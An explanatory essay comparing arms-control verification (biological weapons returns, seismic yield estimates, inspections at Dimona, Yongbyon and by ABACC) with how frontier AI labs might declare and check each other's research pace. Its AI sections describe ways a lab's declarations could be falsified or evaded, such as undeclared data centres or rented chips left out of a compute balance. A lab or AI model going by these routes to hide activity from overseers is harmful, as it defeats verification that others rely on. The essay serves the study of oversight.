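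There are no inspectors, so a member that doubts another's returns can ask for a consultative meeting under a procedure that the members agreed in 1986. They have used it twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to signal his position to another plane. Delegations met in Geneva for three days in August 1997, then submitted technical assessments. Most of the states that submitted them saw no link between the flight and the infestation, but the British chairman reported that the subject was too complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion.

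Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, alleging that laboratories there were doing weapons work with American support. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories worked on public health and on securing dangerous samples. The members could not reach a consensus. Russia then complained to the Security Council and asked it to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

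On both occasions the accused had to answer in public, which it did not have to do about its yearly return. But the meetings had no investigators to gather new evidence and nobody with the authority to rule on it. The 2022 dispute also affected the forms. Russia had already proposed a new one on military biological work in other countries, and some of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed regarded it as politically motivated. One expert would have liked the information but couldn't take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia. AI companies might have the same difficulty if they let a rival help design their reporting form.

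### The working group, up to December 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with the returns and verification on its agenda. The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block it. The consensus rule has already stopped even routine business. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), and they limited the meeting to procedural matters. CBW Events (2025), a monitoring service, reported that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position.

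By the end of August 2026 the delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That included the whole section on the yearly returns, although they had struggled to balance proposals for new forms against voluntary measures. Verification was harder to agree on. Under the draft, another working group would discuss it, and delegations still disagreed about whether any arrangement should be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had held up several paragraphs in August.

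The group's last session was due to begin on 7 December, with five working days to settle the rest. Provisional agreement on a paragraph binds nobody unless the members adopt the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the members adopt the report, its verification section would lead to more talks, and any inspectorate would still be years away.

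One modest proposal would deal with the lack of readers by letting the support unit compile factual information from the returns, so that members could follow trends. Switzerland supported this in August 2025. Iran wanted the text to bar the unit from using open sources. Under that restriction, the unit could report what states had written about themselves but could not compare it with satellite pictures, scientific papers or the press.

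### How similar is AI research?

AI research is dual-use in much the same way. The chips that serve customers can also run experiments, and an agent that writes code for a product can also write code for the next model. A declaration listing a lab's equipment and staff therefore reveals no more about the purpose of the lab's work than Form A does for a biological laboratory.

Biological research has also become harder to observe from outside. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that research which once required growing dangerous microbes on a large scale can now be done with far smaller amounts, so floor space and staff numbers no longer show which sites matter. Much of the sensitive work takes place in laboratories below the highest safety level, which the forms may miss. Frontier AI still needs many chips and a lot of power, so an AI lab can't hide its size as easily. But a better training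 method may start as a few lines of code tested on a small model, which leaves nothing for an outsider to see.

All three American objections to the protocol would come up again in any debate about inspecting AI labs. A developer could cheat by running experiments in an undeclared data centre, inspectors could learn how a lab protects its models, and rivals could learn the lab's methods. Commercial secrecy would probably be a bigger obstacle than in biology, because private companies do most of the frontier work and would be showing it to direct competitors.

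In other respects, declarations would be easier for AI labs. A state with a biological weapons programme could not fill in its forms honestly without admitting that it had breached the treaty, whereas no rule forbids a lab from speeding up its research. If labs agreed on a limit, though, a lab that broke it would have a reason to lie. AI labs can also declare results, such as loss or benchmark scores, while the biological forms mostly cover inputs. And there are only a few frontier developers, each with a strong commercial interest in what the others are doing, so they would almost certainly read each other's declarations.

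### Useful habits and false comfort

Feakes told the delegates in 2025 that the declarations were never meant for judging compliance. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes broad agreement that they contain too little detail for that purpose. The clearest benefit has been to the countries that compile them. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they learned from compiling a declaration what their own ministries and laboratories were doing and where their laws had gaps. An AI company that has never measured how much of its research its agents carry out could benefit in the same way.

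The exchange has also given governments points of contact. By January 2022, 129 members had named an official responsible for the declarations, so a government with a question at least knew whom to ask. Such contacts take little effort to maintain and would be hard to set up during a crisis.

Old returns also give outsiders a baseline. Hunger and Isla could use them to show that the number of declared defence programmes had grown from 12 in 1992 to 21 in 2003. The increase wasn't necessarily reassuring, and Filippa Lentzos argued in an online forum run by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2011) that the main worry had become whether expanding defence programmes were interpreting the Convention "creatively". But the returns at least let critics ask about specific programmes. Even a false entry is useful once other evidence turns up, because others can use that evidence to contradict the state's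 own statement. Russia's Form F remains the official record of a programme that Moscow had denied for years.

One objection to the returns is that they let a state look open while giving up almost nothing. *Doubts About Confidence* argues that states have little incentive to complete burdensome forms unless someone randomly checks their accuracy. The Soviet Union got credit for taking part and faced no penalty for what it left out. Yet there is little sign that its returns reassured anyone. The United States kept accusing it of violating the Convention throughout the 1980s, and returns that few officials read could do little to make them complacent. The danger of false reassurance would be greater among AI labs, which would read each other's declarations closely and might plan their safety testing around them.

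The same work suggests that confidence-building is generally limited to countries that are neither close allies nor bitter enemies, since close allies already trust each other without declarations and bitter enemies won't believe them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published comparable data and endorsed the same statement, may be somewhere between those extremes, but it is much less clear that the US and Chinese governments are.

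## What did seismic monitoring add to declarations about nuclear tests?

Western governments had their own evidence of Soviet nuclear tests, whereas they could not check the Soviet biological returns until a defector told them what the returns left out. A 1963 treaty confined American, Soviet and British tests to underground sites, and a large underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries. A seismometer in Norway could therefore record a Soviet test without the Soviet government's permission. Diplomats call such remote sources of evidence national technical means. The superpowers still argued for more than a decade about what the recordings meant, and settled the argument only by letting each other's scientists into their countries.

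### From a tremor to a number of kilotons

The fastest waves from an explosion, called P waves, travel from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan to Norway, 3,800 kilometres away, in about seven minutes. Wind, surf and traffic also shake the ground, so monitoring stations spread many instruments over several kilometres and add their recordings together, which reinforces the signal and partly cancels the noise. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that an array of 16 instruments is in theory four times as sensitive as one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes a Norwegian array that recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kilotons (the force of 250 tons of TNT) in July 1985, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise.

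Analysts then have to rule out an earthquake. More than 90% of the seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place. For the rest, analysts can compare the strength of different types of waves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides at once and produces strong P waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slide past each other and produce more shear waves, which move the rock sideways. Analysts can also compare an event with older recordings from the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nor test site looked more like those from earlier earthquakes there than those from earlier nuclear tests.

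Mine blasts are harder to rule out because they are also explosions. Seismologists once feared that thousands of them a year would overwhelm the monitoring of a test ban. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) found that detectable blasts were about a hundred times rarer than predicted. Mining companies fire their charges in sequence, a fraction of a second apart, and the ground motion is typically 30 to 100 times weaker than a single well-buried charge of the same total size would cause.

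To estimate the size of an explosion, analysts measure the height of the P wave, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, *m*. It is related to the yield *Y*, in kilotons, by

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Here *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants by recording explosions whose yield they already know. Khalturin and colleagues quote two published results:

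- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Suppose stations around the world record a test of magnitude 6.1. With the Semipalatinsk constants, log *Y* is 1.65 ÷ 0.75, or 2.2, and the yield is about 158 kilotons. With the Nevada constants, log *Y* is 2.69 and the yield is about 491 kilotons.

The difference comes from the rock beneath the two test sites. The western United States is geologically active, and the rock deep under the Nevada site is hot enough to absorb much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and stiff, so it absorbs less. A 150-kiloton explosion would register about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan.

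### The charge of cheating

This mattered because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and the treaty's protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each side to disclose the yield, time, depth and location of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area so that the other could work out the constants. The parties also had to exchange data on rock density and the depth of the water table.

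But the exchange would begin only when both countries ratified the treaty, and the US Senate did not consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. As a result, the Soviet data that might have resolved this doubt stayed in Moscow. The protocol also provided no way to check the declared yields. A government could have declared a 140-kiloton calibration test as 70 kilotons, and its rival would then have estimated all its later tests at half their real size.

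Without Soviet data, the United States started from its own tests and some French ones, and subtracted a "bias correction" for the difference in rock. The dispute was over the size of this correction. With the Nevada formula above, a magnitude of 6.1 means 278 kilotons if the correction is 0.2, but 182 kilotons if it is 0.35. Panels of government-supported seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. In March 1987 the Reagan administration still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

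The charge relied partly on several Soviet tests with magnitudes well above those of American tests at 150 kilotons. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues recalculated the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35. The average yield was 152.7 kilotons from P waves alone and 149.7 with surface waves added, which largely bypass the hot rock. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. If a country tests at a limit, about half its tests will seem to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty.

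The administration also argued that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. This evidence depended less on the rock, because *a* cancels out when analysts compare two tests at one site. A rise from magnitude 5.8 to 6.1 means a 2.5-fold increase in yield with the Semipalatinsk constants and a 2.3-fold increase with the Nevada ones. Both sides could see the trend, but without an agreed starting point it could not prove cheating. The Soviet Union might have been testing below the limit in the first two years rather than right up to it, or it might have moved its bigger tests there from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

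### Calibrating each other's test sites

Outside monitoring near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan began with private scientists. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the site, and the first instruments were recording that summer. In September 1987 the partners set off three chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two 9-ton charges that registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and a 20-ton charge that blew out and registered only 2.7. The largest charge produced the weakest signal, so even an honest figure for the size of a charge can be a poor predictor of the shaking.

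The stations could not establish what a large nuclear test looked like in seismic records, because the Americans first needed to measure the yield of a Soviet nuclear explosion themselves. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, according to White House statements kept by the Reagan Library (1988).

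The American method, called CORRTEX, measured yield with a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Seismometers recorded the same explosions from far away, so each shot provided both a magnitude and a yield that did not depend on what the host country declared. Seismologists later estimated the yield of the Soviet shot at about 112 kilotons.

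The White House wanted CORRTEX to become routine, but the Office of Technology Assessment had argued that calibrating the test site would make most CORRTEX visits unnecessary. It estimated that seismology could already measure Soviet yields to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibration would reduce this to 1.3, the same as CORRTEX. A 150-kiloton test would then be measured at between 115 and 195 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. The remaining error would be mostly random, which a cheating country can't exploit because each extra test over the limit adds to the chance that one will be obviously too big. A constant error is more useful to a cheating country if the other side doesn't know about it.

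A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed both methods for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the joint experiments. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test in October, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so few tests were left to monitor.

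Calibration still improved yield estimates for past tests, because the corrected constants apply to old recordings as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988 that a government which had been cheating would hardly have offered to let its rival calibrate the site. In the terms of Spence's model, the offer was much riskier for a dishonest party than for an honest one. When the Soviet and then the Russian authorities published yields for past tests, researchers could compare them with foreign stations' recordings from the time. Ringdal (1989) found that Norwegian recordings could give very accurate yields for tests at Semipalatinsk. A conference abstract, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), reports a remarkably good fit between reanalysed magnitudes and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

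### The network for a complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified it by its thirtieth anniversary. It is still not in force because all of 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

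The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), runs the monitoring network anyway. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which include seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. The recordings go to a data centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its analysts' bulletins with the signatories, and researchers can apply for access. A government that doubts the analysts or Washington can do its own calculation, whereas in the 1980s the US government kept the constants it used secret.

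The network's best test was North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. It detected all of them, even the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when many stations were still missing. North Korea had told China to expect about 4 kilotons from that first test, so the recordings showed that the bomb had largely failed. About two weeks later, a Canadian station detected radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the blast was nuclear. Seismometers alone could not have provided that evidence. In January 2016 North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but the magnitude was close to that of its 2013 test, far too small for a full-scale hydrogen bomb. It made the same claim in September 2017, and this time the magnitude was about 6.1.

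That is the magnitude in the worked example above, and analysts again disagreed about the yield. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, first estimated 120 kilotons and later 250. Nobody has calibrated the North Korean site with an explosion of known yield. Analysts could use the network's data to refute a claimed yield many times larger than the real one, but not to determine whether the real yield was 120 or 250 kilotons.

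### Small tests and muffled ones

The CTBTO puts the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. A state can try to stay below it by testing very small devices, or by setting off a larger one in a big underground cavity, which spreads the pressure over more rock and muffles the shaking. Both the United States and the Soviet Union tried this technique, called decoupling, during the Cold War. The best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield 70-fold. In hard rock the expected factor is 20 to 40, according to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report summarised by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could secretly dig a cavity big enough to muffle 10 kilotons, but that it is feasible for a kiloton or two. The state would still have to stop gas from leaking out, and could not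 be sure in advance how much the cavity would muffle the explosion.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, accused China of having done this at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020, and said it had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing, as President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. Another American official then gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. On 17 February Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the threshold, and he said that the data alone could not show what had caused them.

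The recording proves little. With the Semipalatinsk constants, the formula converts magnitude 2.75 to about 5 tons of TNT, but those constants come from much larger explosions and may not suit Lop Nor. If a cavity in hard rock had muffled the explosion, the real yield would have been roughly 100 to 200 tons. The event could also have been a small earthquake. NORSAR found strong P waves relative to shear waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake recorded at a single good station can look the same, and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was also inconclusive.

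Kitov searched the network's archive again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that match the shape of earlier ones from the same place. The official bulletin listed one event in the region around Lop Nor for 21 to 23 June 2020, while the search produced 30. Most were in places with a history of earthquakes or industry, and their timing suggested that many were mine blasts. An analyst still needs to review the results of an automatic search like this. But the recordings are worth keeping, because a better method or a more specific accusation can make them informative years later.

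The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site in a dispute of this kind, but only once it is in force, and neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it. The same circular problem arose in 1974. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a CTBTO inspection exercise in Namibia in November. Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reported that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September to improve its detection of muffled tests.

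### Calibrating AI laboratories

A declared number is of little use until both sides know how to interpret it. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on private code, so their results can't be compared directly, just as seismic magnitudes can't be compared directly between test sites with different rock. The labs could calibrate their losses by running the same two freely available models on both sets of code. The first model would show the offset between the scales, and the second, if clearly stronger, would show whether the same improvement changes both losses equally. An outsider would have to watch the tests, or the labs would repeat the flaw in the 1974 protocol.

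This would make the two losses comparable, but a loss does not measure the pace of research. Someone has to measure pace directly at least once, as the cable in the borehole measured yield. METR's assessment of Anthropic came closest to this, and its result could be compared with the improvement in Anthropic's public models over the same months. One visit is not enough to establish a relationship between the two, but if visits to several other labs showed the same relationship, rivals could then infer a good deal about pace from public models alone. The relationship could also change when a lab changes its methods, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan does not change.

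The signals a lab can't avoid giving off also matter. A country can't stop an underground nuclear test from producing seismic waves, whereas an AI lab chooses when to release a model for rivals to test. A lab's buildings and power demand are harder to hide, but they don't show how well its research is going.

The comparison with nuclear testing fails most seriously on efficiency. At a given site, a bigger bomb shakes the ground harder unless the tester spends heavily to muffle it. In AI, a better training method produces the same model with less computing, so faster research can weaken the signal that outsiders measure. A lab that doubled its training efficiency would halve the power needed for its next run without intending to hide anything, and an observer measuring its power use might conclude that it had slowed down.

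Accidents sometimes reveal more, but a rival can't rely on them. Xenon detected over Canada revealed more about North Korea's bomb, and the Hugging Face breach revealed more about OpenAI's prototype. A developer's choice of experiments and the speed at which its good ideas reach the next model produce no signal that outsiders can detect.

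## What happened when research reactors were declared and inspected?

Seismometers can't measure how much plutonium a reactor is making, so a rival usually has to send people inside to find out. In the 1960s American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona eight times and missed the plant where Israel extracted plutonium. In 1992 international inspectors found within a few months that North Korea had made a false declaration. Argentina and Brazil first showed each other their secret plants, then created a joint inspectorate that still operates.

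### One machine, two purposes

A research reactor produces neutrons, which scientists use to make medical isotopes, test materials and train staff. The neutrons also turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, which a government can extract for a bomb. Like an AI lab's chips, a reactor looks the same from outside whichever purpose it serves. In both cases, the best evidence of purpose is a record of how hard the machine ran, for how long and on what.

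The amount of plutonium a natural-uranium reactor makes depends mainly on how much heat it produces. For gas-cooled graphite reactors making weapons-grade plutonium, *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) uses a factor of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is the heat from running at one megawatt for one day. This factor can vary by up to 10%.

plutonium in grams = 0.9 × power in megawatts × days at full power

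Suppose a government declares a reactor of 24 megawatts and runs it for 300 days a year. At that power, the reactor would make about 6.5 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. If its real power were 70 megawatts, it would make about 19 kg in the same 300 days, enough for three. A visitor who checked only the number of days would not detect the extra plutonium.

The refuelling schedule is also evidence of a reactor's purpose. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into isotopes that bomb designers don't want. Engineers measure this exposure, called burn-up, in megawatt-days per tonne of fuel, and Albright puts the limit for weapons-grade plutonium at roughly 800 to 1,000. An operator who keeps replacing fuel at 400 is wasting most of the fuel's energy and probably wants the plutonium.

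### What operators declare and how inspectors check it

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that have no nuclear weapons must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government gives the agency design information for each plant, including its power, its layout and the routes fuel takes in and out. The government also lists its nuclear material and reports every later change. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's records and count the fuel.

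Between visits, the agency relies on equipment. Inspectors put seals on containers and hatches, and a broken seal shows that someone may have opened one. Cameras record the places where an operator could replace spent fuel with dummies. At larger research reactors, inspectors can also install a power monitor, which measures the flow of cooling water and how much it warms up. If 600 kg of water a second leaves the reactor 10°C warmer than it went in, the reactor is producing about 25 megawatts. At 70 megawatts, the same flow would warm by about 28°C.

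This equipment is useful only at sites the inspectors know about. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors in North Korea had to establish that the government's first report was correct and complete. If the government's explanations were inadequate, the agency could request a "special inspection" of other places.

### Guests at Dimona

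France and Israel secretly agreed in 1957 to build a nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert. American diplomats learned of it from a company official in mid-1960 (National Security Archive, 2015). That December, a US intelligence committee reported that the project included a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. The committee was right, but *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) points out that later American assessments treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor.

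President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular visits. In late 1964 Levi Eshkol, by then prime minister, asked to postpone the next one by about a year. American experts calculated that Israel could make 6 to 12 kg of plutonium in two years without a visit, and Washington insisted on an earlier date. It also asked for two full days on site, the operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol refused, and Washington did not push back. The Americans had to come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", according to the ambassador's report, quoted in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021).

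Brown (1965), an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent Congress the team's account of the visit to Dimona. The three visitors asked to start on a Friday afternoon. Their hosts objected that too many people would still be at work and would have to learn the purpose of the visit, so the team got only the Saturday. On arrival, two of the visitors had to leave their cameras in the car. The printed schedule omitted two plants and allowed an hour and a half for lunch. The team cut lunch to half an hour and added the plants, but still could not see every building in its ten and a half hours on site. When the visitors asked about uranium that Israel had bought abroad, their hosts said the question was outside the scope of the visit. The team nevertheless concluded that there was no near-term possibility of a weapons programme there.

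The 1966 team believed it had complete access. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) gives the reactor's output for the year from March 1965 as 739 megawatt-days. That was 7.8% of what it could have produced at its design power of 26 megawatts, and would have made about 0.7 kg of plutonium. According to the records, 40.96 tonnes of uranium had arrived at the site. The team accounted for 40.98 tonnes, partly by counting pieces and partly from Israeli figures.

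But Israel had also bought 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, and everyone at Dimona denied knowing where it was. The operators could have run some of this uranium through the reactor between visits, so the Commission acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since the previous visit. That would have taken about four months at full power. The team thought deliberate deception was unlikely.

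*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that Israel had finished a six-storey underground separation plant at Dimona by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. Dimona's staff spent weeks disguising the site before each American visit. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the US embassy that the plant was finished or nearly so, that the reactor had been running at full capacity, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The American team that visited in April reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

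Israel has never officially confirmed any of this, and some of the details are disputed. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that the Israelis had built a false control room and hidden the lifts to the underground plant behind fake walls. The visitors' reports could hardly settle whether they had been deceived, since a good fake would have looked real to them.

Estimates of the reactor's power also differ. The IAEA still lists it at 26 megawatts, but Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, assume about 39 megawatts for the 1960s because Dimona's director told the Americans in 1961 that it had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each. At that power, 270 days of operation a year would have made about 10 kg of plutonium, some 14 times as much as the log for 1965–66 implied. They think Israel raised the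 power to about 70 megawatts in the early 1970s, but this is less certain because the cooling towers look unchanged in satellite pictures taken since then.

### North Korea's 100 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its whole programme until 1992. Its officials then declared that the "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when damaged fuel rods yielded about 100 grams, far too little for a bomb.

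Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes where technicians had handled freshly separated plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories in Europe and the United States. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, about 5% of which decays into americium-241 each year. Separation removes the americium that has already built up, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. According to Albright, the samples indicated three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

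The waste did not match the declaration either. If the waste and the plutonium had come from the same fuel rods, they would have contained the same mix of isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had got into the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements.

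The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. North Korea might have hidden a few tens of grams from a small Soviet-supplied reactor or several kilograms from its larger one. The volume of waste could have shown which. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, pointed out that separating each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the declared 100 grams would have left 20 cubic metres and 10 kg would have left 2,000.

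American satellite pictures showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had camouflaged shortly before the inspections began. It had covered one with earth and landscaped it, and had piled soil around a two-storey building at the other until only the upper floor was visible. Inspectors had visited that building in September 1992, before they knew about the pictures, and had seen only one storey. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

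Measuring the fuel in the larger reactor could also have shown whether North Korea was lying. North Korea said that nearly all of the fuel had been there since 1986, while American intelligence suspected that operators had replaced much of it during a long shutdown in 1989. Inspectors wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions, because rods near the centre of the core receive several times as much irradiation as those near the edge. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded almost the whole core in less than a month, using a second machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It then offered the inspectors rods from the storage pond. They declined because they could no longer tell where in the core each rod had been, so measuring the rods would not have shown whether North Korea's account was true.

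North Korea did not correct its false declaration after it was caught. In 1998 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that North Korea was still keeping inspectors from monitoring the laboratory's liquid waste tanks. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 safeguards agreement, later told NK News that North Korea probably still had "residual angst" about the IAEA and was unlikely to invite it back without a wider deal.

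### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals outside the NPT, and in the early 1980s each secretly developed a way to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. In 1985 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed a joint system of control. Brazil preferred a working group, according to the Wilson Center. In 1986 a newspaper reported that Brazil had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Alfonsín then invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina knew had worried Brazil. Sarney went in 1987, and in 1988 the two presidents met at Brazil's enrichment plant in Iperó.

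A president can't verify much on a guided tour. But Alfonsín took a limited risk by opening Pilcaniyeu first, as wary rivals should according to Kydd's model, and Brazil reciprocated.

*“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) describes how these visits led to a joint Argentine-Brazilian agency. Experts from both countries spent a year drafting a common system for counting nuclear material. At first they expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but they then realised that if a Brazilian inspector found an anomaly in Argentina, the discovery could itself cause a conflict between the governments. In 1991 the two countries therefore created the joint agency, ABACC, which draws its inspectors from both but reaches its own technical conclusions.

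ABACC also acts as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, which Brazilian officials distrusted partly because they feared industrial espionage. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared ABACC to cotton placed between two crystals. The IAEA took about three years to accept that ABACC could do serious technical work. ABACC now carries out more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities, including some belonging to the Brazilian navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

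Political changes that came before the inspections also contributed to this success. Argentina and Brazil had settled a long dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979, Brazil had quietly helped Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and elected presidents had replaced the generals in both countries. In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime into the test site at Cachimbo to show that the weapons project was over. By the time ABACC's inspectors started work, both governments had good reason to let them confirm that each was keeping its promises.

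### Why the results differed

| Case | Who chose the time and place? | What lasting evidence was there? | Did both sides want reassurance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Mostly Israel | Plutonium and waste, in a plant the visitors never saw | No; Israel wanted time to build a bomb |
| North Korea | The IAEA at declared sites, North Korea elsewhere | Americium, isotope ratios and waste | Apparently not |
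| Argentina and Brazil | The hosts at first, then a joint agency | Nuclear material that inspectors could count | Yes |

Nuclear work leaves lasting evidence, but that didn't help the Americans at Dimona because their hosts decided where they went. In North Korea, inspectors could take swipe samples from the surfaces they wanted to test, and they could still detect work from 1989 three years later. Access and accurate analysis couldn't make North Korea keep cooperating once the results counted against it, but its refusal alerted other governments. The tours of Dimona, by contrast, reassured many officials in Washington.

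The Americans also had a reason to hope for good news from Dimona. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department told the team that evidence of peaceful purposes could help reassure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and so prevent an arms race. This may have made American officials more willing to accept a short tour. AI companies could be similarly tempted to accept limited checks if they had assured investors or governments that an exchange of declarations was working.

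Secrecy was a concern in all three cases. Israel's representative told the 1966 team that Israel would not accept IAEA inspectors, because Egypt might obtain details of Dimona from the agency's files in Vienna. North Korea objected that inspectors would enter military sites. Argentina and Brazil dealt with the problem by using inspectors whom their own nuclear commissions had trained.

CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, attributes ABACC's survival partly to equal checks on both sides and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. It doubts that the same model would suit cooperation over critical minerals, where Brazil and Argentina compete for profits. AI developers may share a fear of losing control of their models, but they also compete for profits.

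### Computing leaves fewer traces

An AI lab could draw up a balance for its chips like the one the Americans drew up for Dimona's uranium. A lab with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and its declared compute split, including idle time, would have to add up to that total. Chips that the lab rented elsewhere and left out would be the equivalent of the Argentine uranium. Even an accurate balance would be less informative than a reactor's, because an hour on a chip produces no fixed amount of progress.

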